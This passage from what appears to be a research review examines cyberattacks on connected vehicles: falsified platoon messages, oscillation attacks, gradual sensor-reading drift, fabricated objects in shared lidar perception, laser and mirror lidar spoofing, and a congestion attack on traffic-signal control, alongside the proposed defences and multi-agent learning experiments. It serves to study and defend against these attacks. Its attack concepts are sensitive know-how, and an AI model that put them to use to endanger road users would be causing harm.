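Falling back to ACC worked in Amoozadeh and colleagues' simulations, where the cars were 16 metres apart. If two cars are travelling at speed v and the follower brakes just as hard as the car ahead but τ seconds later, it travels vτ metres further before stopping, so it needs a gap of at least that length. With 16 metres at 20 m/s, the follower can tolerate a delay of 0.8 seconds. With 5 metres at 100 km/h, it can tolerate only 0.18 seconds. Cars typically send ten messages a second, so two missing messages use up that margin before the car has detected a problem.

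A car that switches from CACC to ACC in time responds more slowly but still has CACC's short gap until it drops back. Widening the gap by 10 metres while driving 2 m/s slower than the car ahead takes five seconds. If the leader brakes hard during that time, the car is worse off than one that used ACC all along. A false message is harder to handle than a missing one, because a missing message is obvious, while a plausible false one has to be detected first, and the car may be speeding up in response to it in the meantime.

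This is the main safety argument for observation-only driving. An ACC car doesn't respond faster than a CACC car, but its gap already allows for its slower response, and it has no faster mode to lose.

### Attacks on cars that only watch

ACC cars are vulnerable too, and the simplest attack on them requires only a car. In *CPS: An Efficiency-Motivated Attack Against Autonomous Vehicular Transportation* (2013), Ryan Gerdes, Chris Winstead and Kevin Heaslip studied a platoon in which each car responds to its neighbours' movements as if springs and dampers joined them. One malicious car speeds up and slows down slightly, and the others spend energy keeping their distance. The attacker could raise the energy use of surrounding cars by 20% to 300%. Alipour-Fanid and colleagues report that the attack is most effective from near the rear of the platoon, which makes sense only if cars also respond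 to the car behind them. Ordinary ACC responds only to the car ahead, so a malicious driver among ordinary ACC cars can disrupt only the traffic behind.

In *Vehicular Platooning in an Adversarial Environment* (2015), Soodeh Dadras, Gerdes and Rajnikant Sharma described an attack that causes collisions rather than just waste. The attacker changes the settings of its own car's controller, then moves back and forth at one of the platoon's resonant frequencies. The oscillation grows until cars collide. They proved that the attack can succeed from any position in the platoon, at frequencies the other cars can physically follow. The platoon's stability conditions don't rule it out, because they apply only when every car runs its intended controller.

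In both attacks, the malicious car really moves as the other cars perceive it to, whereas a message can be false. The other cars therefore have no signature to check and no sensor reading to reject. If the movement seems suspicious, a following car could leave a longer gap, which would reduce road capacity, or a human driver could overtake.

An attacker can also corrupt what one car senses without tampering with the others. Wang (2024), in *An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles*, simulated ten cars driving at 21 m/s. The second car uses adaptive cruise control (ACC) and gets false readings of its gap and relative speed for 30 seconds. For attacks meant to go unnoticed, Wang requires that the false gap never grow faster than the true one and never shrink while the true one grows. Under these conditions the car always errs on the side of caution,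 so it doesn't hit anything and seems to have a timid driver.

In Wang's simulation, the ACC car keeps a gap of about 57 metres at 21 m/s and brakes by 0.02 m/s² for every metre the perceived gap falls short of that. In the mildest attack, the perceived gap is about 10% less than the true one, and the car starts to brake at roughly 0.1 m/s², which a passenger would hardly feel. In the harshest, the perceived gap is only a tenth of the true one, and the car brakes at about 1 m/s². The slowdown travels back through the cars behind and lasts well beyond the 30 seconds. The mild attack has little effect on the traffic, but the stronger ones disturb it considerably and raise fuel consumption along the whole line. When Wang dropped the conditions, the attacked car came to a complete stop in one run and hit the car ahead in two others.

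In *Assessing the energy impacts of cyberattacks on low-level automated vehicles*, Stern, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated subtle attacks on several cars at once. They put 20 cars on a ring road, half with adaptive cruise control (ACC), and attacked half of the ACC cars. The attacks substantially reduced traffic flow and had a smaller effect on fuel consumption. The researchers designed every run to be free of collisions, so the results apply to congestion but not to safety.

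The most recent of these simulations does end in a crash. In *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026) gave an ACC car false readings of its own speed. Such cars usually pass their readings through a Kalman filter, which moves its estimate only a fraction K of the way towards each new reading. This reduces the effect of random errors, which cancel out, but fails against an attacker who always errs in the same direction, though engineers have tended to assume that the filter protects the car. Suppose K is 0.2, the estimate is 25 m/s, and anything above 27 m/s would violate the safe distance. A single false reading would have to exceed 35 m/s to push the estimate over that limit, which is easy to spot. But three false readings of 30 m/s in a row would raise the estimate to 26, then 26.8, then 27.4 m/s.

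The step from a wrong estimate to a collision is less convincing. In Ben Othmane and colleagues' published control law, a speed reading that is too high increases the car's target gap, which should slow the car down. A reading that is too low would be more likely to cause a crash. Despite the high reading, their simulated car sped up and closed in on the car ahead, as cars had in the same group's earlier simulations, so the result may depend on details of the program that the equations leave out.

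On this evidence, an attacker can make ACC cars a nuisance, but to cause a crash it has to make a platoon oscillate at the right frequency or take control of a sensor or its software. Against a short-gap CACC platoon, a radio and a valid certificate may be enough to cause a crash.

### What a certificate proves

The US Department of Transportation developed the Security Credential Management System to issue certificates to cars. *Application level attacks on Connected Vehicle Protocols*, by Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, explains that a car enrols once and then receives short-term certificates under pseudonyms, each valid for between five minutes and a few days. The car signs its safety messages with one pseudonym and then switches to another, so that receivers can check a message without being able to track the car for months.

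The signature shuts out outsiders and also stops anyone from altering another car's messages, so it should stop the attack with the false 6 m/s² as Amoozadeh and colleagues simulated it. They call their roadside attacker an insider and conclude that signatures would not have helped, but the attacker rewrites beacons that other cars sent, and its own valid certificate doesn't let it sign in their names. A certified insider can still lie about itself. If it drives in the platoon, the car directly behind will act on the lie, and the cars further back will respond to that car's real movements. A lying platoon leader affects more cars, since under the constant-spacing rule every follower uses the leader's data.

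Checking signatures takes computation, and Amoozadeh and colleagues point out that an attacker could flood a car with more messages than its security hardware can check.

Abdo and colleagues read through the code of a published platooning protocol to look for attacks that remain possible when every message has a valid signature. In one attack, two platoons drive in the same lane, too far apart to receive each other's messages, and the attacker drives between them. It relays the front platoon's beacons to the rear platoon. The signatures are genuine and recent, so the rear leader accepts the beacons. The leader then uses its own sensor to check for a car ahead, detects the attacker's car, and mistakes it for the last car of the front platoon. It asks to merge, the attacker relays the request and the reply, and the whole rear platoon accelerates to its maximum speed to catch up with the distant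 front platoon.

The rear leader used both messages and observation here. The messages did come from a platoon, and there was a car ahead, but the leader wrongly took that car for the platoon because radar can detect a car but can't read its certificate. Cross-checking messages against sensor data helps against many lies, but it needs a reliable link between the identity in a message and the object the sensor detects.

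In a simpler attack, the attacker reports an obstacle that doesn't exist. A platoon that is still far away can't check the report, so it slows down or changes lanes. An ACC car, which relies on its own short-range sensors, wouldn't receive the false report, but it would also get no advance warning of a real obstacle.

### Detecting a lie and giving up messages gradually

Since a certified car can still send false messages, receivers also need misbehaviour detection, which checks each message against the receiver's other information. Bruce DeBruhl and colleagues built an early version in *Is Your Commute Driving You Crazy?* (2015). In one of their attacks, collision induction, the attacker brakes hard while reporting that it is accelerating, so that the car behind speeds up and hits it. As a defence, each car predicts how the car ahead should move, compares the prediction with the actual movement,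 and switches to ACC if they don't match.

*Resilient Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* describes RACCON, a system that reduces its reliance on messages more gradually. A small neural network learns from normal driving alone to predict what acceleration the car's controller should produce. It needs no examples of attacks, which are scarce. If the controller's actual output is too far from the prediction, the car treats the message as unreliable, reads its sensors more often and calculates the leader's acceleration from changes in its measured speed. It can then continue with a corrected form of CACC, or use a second network that relies only on sensors. A final check calculates the gap that would result if the leader stopped suddenly, and accepts only options that keep this gap between CACC's 0.55 seconds and ACC's 1.2 seconds. If neither option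 passes, the car falls back to ACC.

RACCON relies on accurate radar readings, so an attacker who can falsify both the radar and the messages can evade it. It also has to ignore small deviations to avoid frequent false alarms. Its designers tune the threshold so that an attack too small to detect has no perceptible effect on the car. However, they consider only two cars at a time, and in a line that isn't string stable, a deviation that doesn't matter to the first follower can grow from car to car.

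Recent research on jamming has examined when a car should switch to a fallback controller. In 2025, Malik and colleagues extended the constant-spacing controller with two kinds of fallback. The first is a dedicated controller that uses radar and widens the gap. One version takes over only when communication fails completely, while another responds to partial loss and tries to keep as much cooperation as it can. The second kind of fallback switches to standard ACC whenever the car detects missing messages. Switching early protects cars that are following too closely to switch late. But radios lose messages even without an attacker, and a car that widens its gap after every loss gives up much of the added road capacity that justified using radio.

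Alsuhaim, Rayamajhi and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Time Headway in Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control to Network Reliability*, note that earlier fallback strategies assumed a fixed time gap between cars, and propose adjusting it to how well the network is working. A platoon could then drive close together when the channel was clear and already have some room when it got worse.

For ACC cars, Ben Othmane and colleagues propose a blunter defense against their speed attack. A detector monitors the car's internal network. When it raises an alarm, the car ignores the suspect reading and brakes. They prove that this prevents a collision if, among other things, the detector is never wrong and raises the alarm within the reaction time that the safe gap already includes. Real detectors reach 97 to 99% accuracy, and in the team's simulations the time before a crash rose sharply once accuracy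 passed about 95%.

Their measure leaves out the harm done by false alarms. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine readings and checks ten readings a second, it will order emergency braking about every ten seconds. In the proof, the alarm also stays on once triggered, so the car brakes to a halt. An attacker who can't cause a collision could therefore trigger the alarm instead, making the car stop in front of the traffic behind it. A false alarm can do much less harm under CACC, because a car that rejects its messages can still use its sensors and fall back to a longer gap instead of making an emergency stop. An ACC car that rejects its sensor readings has no other information to drive by.

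### What the simulations leave open

A simulated attack shows how a particular controller fails in particular traffic. Whether a real car would also fail depends on things the programmers had to simplify. Van der Heijden and colleagues treat jamming as messages that fail to arrive. Malik simulates the radio signal itself, but in some experiments it fades with distance as if in empty space, without the reflections from the road and other vehicles that can change which messages get through. Wang's cars have no reaction delay. Amoozadeh's drive straight in one lane and never leave the platoon. The controllers are mostly published academic designs. A manufacturer could well add an independent emergency brake that overrides them, which might prevent many of the collisions in the constant-spacing runs.

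Outdoor tests are hard to arrange, partly because European Union law forbids jamming public radio frequencies. Malik's physical jamming experiments took place in a shielded chamber and used video streams, not moving cars.

Simulations also cannot show how likely an attack is. The programmer grants the attacker a certificate, a place in the platoon or access to a sensor, but how hard these are to get determines which attacks anyone would attempt. None of these simulations tests the same attacker, with the same resources, against both an ACC line and a CACC line, each designed to run as safely as it can. Any comparison of the two therefore has to draw on simulations in which the attackers have different powers, the cars keep different gaps, and the outcomes range from wasted fuel to a pile-up.

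## Misleading a car through shared data and through its own sensors

The cars in a platoon send one another a few numbers about their own movement. In collaborative perception, cars also share what they sense around them, so a car can learn about a cyclist it can't see but another car can. A dishonest car can then report objects that don't exist or conceal real ones.

### What cars gain by sharing what they sense

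Most of this research uses lidar, which records the surroundings as a cloud of points. Cars can share their data at three stages. In early fusion, they send the raw points, which preserves the most detail but takes a lot of bandwidth. In intermediate fusion, each car runs its points through part of a neural network and sends the resulting feature map, a grid of numbers that summarises what is at each spot. In late fusion, each car sends only its finished detections, usually a box around each object. Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, describe intermediate fusion as the dominant approach because it balances bandwidth against accuracy.

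Sharing features can greatly improve a car's detection of objects. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored detection in simulated traffic by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with every missed or invented object. A car on its own scored 56, and a group of five sharing features scored 81. When two of the five sent false features, the score dropped to between 11 and 17. Without a defence, the attack therefore left the car worse off than if it had ignored every message.

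These scores count all objects, hidden or not. If something completely blocks a car's view of an object, its lidar can't detect the object, and the car depends entirely on data from other cars. In *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that removing one car from a simulated group lowered average precision by 5 to 11 points, depending on the detection system, which gives some idea of how much one extra viewpoint adds.

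### Inserting and removing objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studied an attacker who controlled one car in a simulated group of three to five. The attacker tried to make a non-existent car appear at a chosen place within 30 metres of the victim, or to make a real one disappear. The study ran 300 scenarios for each goal.

| What the cars share | Success at inserting a car | Success at removing a car |
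|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 86% | 87% |
| Feature maps | 90% | 99% |
| Finished boxes | 99% | 0.3% |

An insertion counted as a success if the victim detected anything overlapping the target area, which is a generous test. Removal almost always fails when cars share finished boxes, because the attacker can add a box but can't delete one an honest car has sent. When cars share raw points or features, the victim's software combines all the evidence before it decides what is there, so false evidence can outweigh true evidence. Sharing boxes isn't safe either, because, as Zhang, Zhang and Mao point out, an attacker can send a slightly displaced box that replaces the correct one when the software merges duplicates.

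Zhang, Jin and colleagues also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and replayed it, with false data added, to the self-driving software Baidu Apollo. In one scene, the victim was turning right while the attacker stood on another road more than 30 metres away. The attacker inserted a false car, which appeared in 76% of the frames over five seconds, and Apollo stopped to give way to it. In another scene, the victim was pulling out of a parking space and the attacker hid a car coming from behind. That car reappeared only in the last five of 50 frames, which was too late, and Apollo reported a collision. The software was running on recordings, so no real car crashed.

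Such an attack would barely change average precision. In the simulated scenes, precision outside the target area fell by less than four points. Average precision is useful for measuring how much shared data improves detection, but a car can score well even if it misses the one object it is about to hit.

As a defence, Zhang, Jin and colleagues have each car share a map of the ground that marks every area as free, occupied or unknown. If one car's map shows free ground where the combined data shows a vehicle, the system raises an alarm. They report that this detects 91.5% of attacks with a false alarm rate of about 3%, although their detailed results show lower detection rates, 81 to 84%, for the attacks in the table. The defence works only if at least one honest car can see the area in question, which is often not the case in the places where a car most needs information from others.

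### Lies too small to notice

Even sensors that haven't been tampered with give slightly different readings, so a defence has to tolerate small differences. The map check ignores differences smaller than about 2.7 square metres. If an attacker shifts the reported position of a real, four-metre-long car half a metre sideways, the false box covers only 4 × 0.5 = 2 square metres of free ground, so the check ignores it.

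Zhang, Zhang and Mao built an attack that exploits this gap. It shifts the apparent position of a real car near the victim by at most half a metre in each frame. A single shift has little effect, but self-driving software tracks objects from frame to frame and predicts where they will go. After three frames, the tracked position was off by about 1.4 metres and the predicted path by 3 to 5 metres, which can make a car in the next lane seem to be cutting in.

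They then ran the attack in a closed-loop simulation, where the victim drives according to what it perceives. The victim braked for no reason on 9 of 12 clear roads (75%), losing about half its speed within a second. In ten other runs, the attack made a stationary obstacle in the victim's lane appear to be outside it. In four of these the victim braked late, with less than 1.5 seconds left before impact instead of 2.6. With only 12 roads, the true rate of false braking could well be below half or above 90%. The set-up also favoured the attacker, because no third car was sharing data that could contradict the false data.

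On recorded data, the attack was less effective with real traffic than with simulated traffic. It brought the other car's predicted path within three metres of the victim in 7 to 11% of the real scenes, compared with 19 to 50% of the simulated ones. Existing defences, set to a 5% false alarm rate, still detected only 4 to 13% of the attacks, while flagging cars at random would detect 5%.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao's own defence first picks out objects that could affect the victim's driving. It compares the shared detection of each object with the victim's own, and where the two differ, it checks the cars' features around that object. It detected 58 to 84% of the attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real ones, but it depends on the attacker sending unusually strong features to outweigh those of honest cars. In single-frame tests on real recordings, a version of the attack with features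 of normal strength still moved the object close to the intended place 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the full attack. The defence detected only 9% of these normal-strength attempts.

The victim's own sensors had a view of that car throughout. The victim could ignore shared data about anything it can detect itself, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider doing this reliably, without losing information about hidden objects, an open problem.

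### Getting an honest car excluded

A defence could also become stricter and exclude any car that disagrees with the rest. Liu and colleagues found a way to make such a defence exclude honest cars without sending any false messages. Their attacker places an object on the road, for instance towed behind a vehicle, with a shape that lidar software recognises as a car from the side but not from directly behind. The honest car following it reports no vehicle there. Other honest cars see the object from the side and report a vehicle, so the defence classifies the following car as dishonest.

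The most vulnerable defence tested, MATE, keeps a trust score for each car and lowers it when the car fails to report something it should have been able to detect. In simulation, the attack made MATE distrust the honest car in 88% of cases, compared with 13% when an ordinary vehicle was in the same place. In scenes based on real recordings, the rate was 55%, up from 28%. The rates without an attack are high because reports from honest cars often conflict.

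The attack rarely affected another defence, ROBOSAC, because ROBOSAC compares whole scenes, and one disputed object among many hardly changes the comparison. ROBOSAC also misses nearly all of Zhang, Zhang and Mao's small shifts, in this case because it matches boxes that overlap, so a slightly displaced box counts as normal. Liu and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a defence sensitive enough to catch a lie about one object is also easier to turn against an honest car.

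Losing an honest car's data reduced average precision by up to 6 points, and would matter most if only that car could see some danger. The physical evidence for the 88% figure is limited, because Liu and colleagues built the shape behind it only as a 1:35 model. They built two other objects at full size and confirmed with a stationary lidar that detection depended on the viewing angle. The attacker also has to know the detection software and the defence in advance.

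One proposed defense is for each car to run the same check on its own perception and mark any doubtful area as uncertain. The other cars leave that area out when they judge whether to trust the car. This cut the attack's success rate against MATE from 88% to 29%. A dishonest car could mark an area as uncertain to protect its reputation, but the others would then also ignore its data about that area.

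Yu and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that any car's data may be false, including data from the car running the defence, whose own sensors an attacker may have fooled. No car can then serve as the reference, so they compare each lidar frame with the previous one, since the traffic around a car changes little between frames. They measure similarity as the number of matching objects divided by the number of distinct objects across the two frames. This ratio averages about 0.8 in honest data and rarely exceeds 0.3 under attack.

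In every frame, the defence splits the cars into two groups and compares what each group perceives with the last accepted frame. A group that includes a car sending false data should fail. If k cars send false data and the groups are random, a given group contains none of them with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the share of groups that pass gives an estimate of k. The cars that have never been in a passing group are the suspects. With five cars, two of them sending false data, the method recovered 79 to 87% of the precision the attacks had removed. (The abstract describes these figures as shares of the original precision, but they match the recovered share of the loss.) The cars scored about 70 with the defence, well above the 56 a car achieves alone, so sharing was still worthwhile under attack in this test.

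The method assumes that the first frame is correct, so an attacker who lies from the start could corrupt the reference. It also slows down in larger groups: five cars need about four frames, but 20 can need 500, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that disrupt the entire scene. If a single car disappears from a scene of ten and everything else matches, the similarity is 9/10 = 0.9, higher than the average for honest data, so the defence would probably miss a lie about one object. For the same reason, it would probably not exclude the honest car in Liu and colleagues' attack.

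### One car's messages at a junction

False messages can also affect drivers whose cars have no radio. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018), a University of Michigan study, examined a traffic-light controller developed with sponsorship from the US Department of Transportation. Cars broadcast their position and speed, and the controller uses these broadcasts to time the lights so as to minimise total delay. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, it had reduced delay by 26.6%.

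The attacker in the study has one car with a valid certificate, parked near the junction. The car sends false data about its own position and speed. In simulation, this raised total delay by up to 68.1%. Without an attack, the system reduces delay to 0.734 times that of a junction without it, so the attack can make delay up to 23.4% longer than if there were no system (0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234).

One car out of more than a hundred can have that much influence because the roadside computer has only a few seconds to calculate each plan, so it looks only a few stages ahead. It first picks the plans that leave the fewest cars waiting at the end, and only then minimises delay. The last car to arrive can therefore determine the whole plan, even if its reported position is false. A faster computer would fix this weakness but not a second one. Until at least 95% of cars have the radio, which could take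 25 to 30 years, the controller has to estimate the positions of cars without it from the reports of the others, and a false report distorts that estimate too.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a real junction using traffic they counted in an hour of video. Cars waiting to turn left filled their lane and blocked the lanes beside it. While this lasted, 22% of vehicles took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute.

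The gain and the loss are both measured as changes in delay, so they can be compared. If every attack added 68.1% to the delay, the system would still reduce delay overall unless it was under attack more than about 53% of the time. This is only a rough estimate, because the gain comes from field tests and the loss from a worst case in simulation. An average also does not reflect how serious a complete blockage could be, for instance for an ambulance.

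The original attacker knew how the controller worked. *Impact Evaluation of Falsified Data Attacks on Connected Vehicle Based Traffic Signal Control* (Huang, Wong and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who lacks this knowledge and trains a substitute model of the controller to plan the attack. As a defence, *Detecting Data Spoofing in Connected Vehicle based Intelligent Traffic Signal Control* (Shen, Wan and colleagues) proposes comparing the cars' messages with data from roadside sensors. The junction would then use observation to check the messages, so an attacker would have to fool the sensors as well as falsify the messages.

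### Fooling the sensors of real vehicles

An attacker can also interfere with a car's sensing instead of its messages. Researchers have tried this on real vehicles, mostly at very low speeds. In earlier lidar trials, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h and the attacker was within 15 metres.

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues set up a roadside laser, with an infrared camera to find the target's lidar and a motor to keep the laser pointed at it. The laser overwrites the lidar's real measurements, so objects within a region about 20 degrees wide vanish from its readings. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) achieves a similar effect with electromagnetic interference from a car driving close to the victim. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) describes how a laser can make a car miscalculate its position, which many self-driving cars work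 out by comparing lidar readings with a map. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes a trial in which false radar signals simulated situations such as emergency braking and a change in the car ahead's behaviour under cruise control.

| Trial | Target | Attacker's distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, high speed | Car with lidar at 60 km/h | From 110 m | Objects hidden at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 m away |
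| Sato and colleagues, full system | Vehicle under self-driving software at 5 km/h | Roadside | Failed to detect a car-sized object and hit it |
| *PhantomLiDAR* | Car with lidar below 10 km/h | Within 4 m | Objects hidden more than 80% of the time |
| *SLAMSpoof* | Ground vehicle with lidar | Not stated | Position wrong by more than 4.2 m |
| *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* | Lincoln MKZ with radar | Not stated | Five scenarios feasible, no rates |

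The 20 metres in the first row is roughly the distance a car needs to brake from 60 km/h, so an object that reappears at that point does so too late. But the high-speed runs measured only whether the lidar lost the object. The test in which self-driving software drove into something took place at 5 km/h, on a private road at night. The attack also needs a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height. Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which prevents many attacks that insert objects. Sato and colleagues could still hide objects from these lidars, although they needed to know the scan timing for some models.

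A position error of 4.2 metres is more than the width of a lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) notes that such attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where there are many features to compare with the map, and presents one that works there. It also proposes a defence that needs no messages or new equipment. The car estimates its movement from its motion sensors and raises an alarm if the lidar position departs from that estimate.

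Some attacks need no electronics. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses flat mirrors to redirect a lidar's beams, which can create a phantom obstacle or hide a real one. In the experiments, these attacks caused dangerous behaviour in the self-driving software Autoware.

The evidence on cameras and satellite positioning is thinner. According to a research summary on daily.dev, attacks on commercial traffic-sign readers succeeded up to 100% of the time against particular functions but didn't carry over to others, partly because such systems remember where they have detected a sign. *PaniCar* (2025) cites a demonstration by the security company Regulus in which false satellite signals made a Tesla Model 3 turn off a highway. Regulus reported this result itself, and no controlled trial on a production car supports it with a success rate.

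Fooling one sensor is often not enough, because cars combine several sensors and an error in one matters only if it outweighs the others. *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and traced whether each error would reach the car's steering and brakes. False satellite signals, for example, can usually be controlled only to within metres, and the car also has lidar, cameras and motion sensors. Printed patterns that fool a camera lose much of their effect as the car moves and the viewing angle changes. Spoofing an obstacle within five metres remains hard on modern lidar, but a spoofed vehicle further away can still make a car brake hard because the software predicts that their paths will cross. Prediction also makes small errors urgent, as with the half-metre shifts.

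### Comparing the two routes

An attacker who sends false data to other cars needs a car that they accept as a member. The attacker must also know the victim's detection software, but can study their own copy if all cars run the same model. Attacking a sensor requires no credentials, though the more powerful attacks require specialised equipment and skill. Attacks that use mirrors require neither and are probably the cheapest of all.

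An attacker who sends false messages sometimes has to be nearby. In Zhang, Zhang and Mao's attack, the car whose position is falsified has to be within about 40 metres of the attacker, while Sato and colleagues' laser worked from 110 metres. In practice, though, a false message doesn't have to stay aimed at a small moving target as a laser does, so the attacker in the junction study could park and do nothing else.

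The number of victims depends on who uses the false information. A laser affects one lidar at a time. A mirror or a specially shaped object can affect many cars, but only as each comes into the right position. False shared data can reach every car that uses it, although the perception studies measured the effect on a single victim. The junction attack delays everyone on the approach because one controller uses the false data to set lights that all the drivers must obey. The reach of a false message therefore depends less on radio range than on whether a shared system relies on it.

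A car can use its own sensors to check a message about an object in plain view, and the half-metre attack succeeds only because the software gives the shared data too much weight. If the object is supposedly hidden, the car can check the message only if another honest car can see that spot. But hidden objects tend to be further away. Zhang, Zhang and Mao found that in a typical earlier attack on blind spots, the nearest false object was more than 20 metres from the victim. An attacker therefore often has to choose between a lie that is hard to check and one the car must react to immediately.

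A car can check a fooled sensor against its other sensors. If it also receives messages, it can check the sensor against other cars' reports, which an observation-only car can't do. This benefit depends on whether those reports can override the car's own view. In Zhang, Jin and colleagues' map check, the victim's own map overrides the others unless a separate test has found its lidar to be compromised. If a laser hid a stopped vehicle and made the road look free, the car would raise an alert about the disagreement but keep its own false map and discard the correct reports.

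## Learning experiments with the message channel on and off

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, researchers can train one team with a message channel and another without it. The second team learns to work by observation alone, so it is a fair baseline for measuring what messages add. However, nearly all of these teams exist only in simulation.

### How agents learn what to send

Nobody tells these agents what their messages should mean. Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, introduced an early system called CommNet, in which a neural network turns each agent's observation into a vector, or list of numbers, h. Each agent then receives the average of the other agents' vectors, c, and computes a new vector from the two:

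new h = σ(H h + C c).

H and C are tables of weights that all the agents share, and σ is a fixed non-linear function. After a round or two of messaging, each agent chooses an action and the team gets a reward. The training algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that should raise the reward. Because one agent's vector is an input to the others' networks, the algorithm can calculate how a small change in a message would have altered what the receivers did. An experimenter can close the channel by setting c to zero.

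Many real channels carry only discrete symbols, which training can't adjust by small amounts. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) addresses this with a method called DIAL. During training, the agents send real numbers with some noise added, and corrections pass back from receiver to sender. After training, an agent sends a 1 if its number is positive and a 0 if it isn't. Without those corrections, a sender has to learn by trial and error, and is rewarded only when it sends something useful and the receiver happens to interpret it correctly.

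One test was a riddle in which a warden takes prisoners, one at a time and at random, to a room with a light bulb. The prisoners can communicate only by leaving the bulb on or off, and one of them must announce when everybody has been there. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a student review by Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), compares DIAL, which has a message channel, with an earlier method whose agents must learn to use the bulb through their ordinary actions. With three prisoners, both methods reached a perfect score with the same code, but the message channel made that code much easier to find. DIAL needed about 1,000 rounds of play, and the earlier method needed about 20,000. With four prisoners, the earlier method sometimes learned nothing useful in 500,000 rounds.

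### Crossing a junction

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also devised a traffic task that later researchers adopted. Up to ten cars cross a junction on a grid of 14 by 14 squares. At each step, a car either moves forward one square or brakes. It can see only the squares next to it but can message every other car. A run of 40 steps fails if any two cars collide.

| Task and type of network | Success without messages | Success with messages |
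|---|---|---|
| One junction, no memory | 79.4% | 97.8% |
| One junction, simple memory | 80.5% | 92.4% |
| One junction, longer memory | 90.6% | 98.4% |
| Four linked junctions, simple memory | 73.1% | 77.5% |

Messages helped in every case, and they helped more when the cars could see less. Cars with no vision succeeded 90% of the time if they could send messages. Longer memory also helped. It brought the silent cars to 90.6%, close to the 92.4% for messaging cars with simple memory. Memory probably lets a car keep track of others after they leave its view.

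How much a channel helped depended on the design of the messages. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues made the cars learn discrete symbols by trial and error, success at the single junction rose by only one to five points over silence. *TarMAC* (2018) later had agents attach a label to each message, which receivers use to judge how relevant the message is to them. On the four linked junctions, silent cars succeeded 74.1% of the time and CommNet 78.9%, while *TarMAC* reached 84.6% with one round of messages per step and 97.1% with two.

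The silent teams in such comparisons may also be weaker than they need to be. In another of Sukhbaatar and colleagues' tests, five agents must each pull a different one of five levers, and each knows only its own identity number. On average, the agents pulled 94% of the levers with messages and 59% without. Five agents choosing at random would pull an average of 1 − (4/5)⁵, or 67%, of the levers. The silent team therefore did worse than chance, and the comparison overstates what the messages added.

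### Training with messages and working without them

A more recent study, *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), gives the silent team much better training. Its system has two versions, one that uses messages in operation and one that doesn't. During training, both versions have a communication module that learns which agents should exchange messages and what the messages should contain.

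In the message-free form, each agent also learns to compress its own observation into 32 numbers. During training, two extra networks, called decoders, work from those numbers. One tries to reconstruct the message that the communication module produced for the agent. The other tries to reconstruct privileged information, meaning facts available in the simulator but not to the agent in operation, such as its teammates' internal states. Training penalises the agent for errors in either reconstruction, so it learns to estimate, from what it can observe, much of what its teammates would have told it. Once training ends, the researchers remove the decoders and the messages. In the form with messages, the messages go directly to the network that chooses actions, and training uses only the decoder for privileged information.

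Lee and colleagues tested both forms on ten simulated robotic tasks. Cars crossed a junction without traffic lights or manoeuvred in a car park, small wheeled robots moved materials, pairs of four-legged robots herded sheep, and pairs of robotic hands opened bottles. The message-free form earned the highest reward on seven tasks and the messaging form on the other three. Both forms earned more than four established methods on every task.

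Six of the ten tasks involve only two agents. In the three tasks with four-legged robots, each robot also observes its partner's position and orientation directly, so a message can add little. The junction is a better test of messages because the number of cars can grow.

| Cars at the junction | Success without messages | Success with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| 8 | 97.1% | 98.3% |
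| 32 | 92.8% | 95.5% |
| 48 | 86.6% | 91.0% |

The advantage of messages grows with the number of cars, from nothing at four to 4.4 percentage points at 48. The trend is plausible but uncertain, because each figure averages only four training runs and the reported spread at 32 cars is 16 to 19 points either way. The training method made a far bigger difference. Without messages, an established method fell from 98.5% with four cars to 33.5% with 48. Better training added about 53 points to the 48-car result, and messages added about four more.

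Lee and colleagues conjecture that the message-free form does well because its agents learn about the world by reconstructing privileged information, not because they are silent. Adding the decoder that reconstructs this information to two rival messaging systems also improved most of their results, which supports the conjecture. But this can't fully explain the message-free form's good results, because the messaging form has that decoder too. A likely difference is that the messaging form has to use a single set of numbers as both the message and the agent's picture of the world. Removing the decoder that reconstructs messages also hurt the message-free form badly on several tasks, so its agents coordinate well without sending messages partly because they trained with them.

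### Whether the silent form is safer

Lee and colleagues cite resistance to attack as one reason to avoid messages. Their evidence comes from a small version of the grid junction, where a messaging team succeeded almost every time. When an attacker replaced every message with random numbers, the team's success rate fell by about 60%. Cutting message precision from 32 bits per number to 8 or 2 lowered the success rate by 10 to 30%.

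The cars in this test know their own routes but can't see any other car, so they depend completely on messages and have no observations to check them against or fall back on if they fail. The attacker also controls every message from every car, whereas an insider in one car would control only that car's messages. The attack is mild in one respect, because it uses random numbers and a clever attacker could choose more harmful ones.

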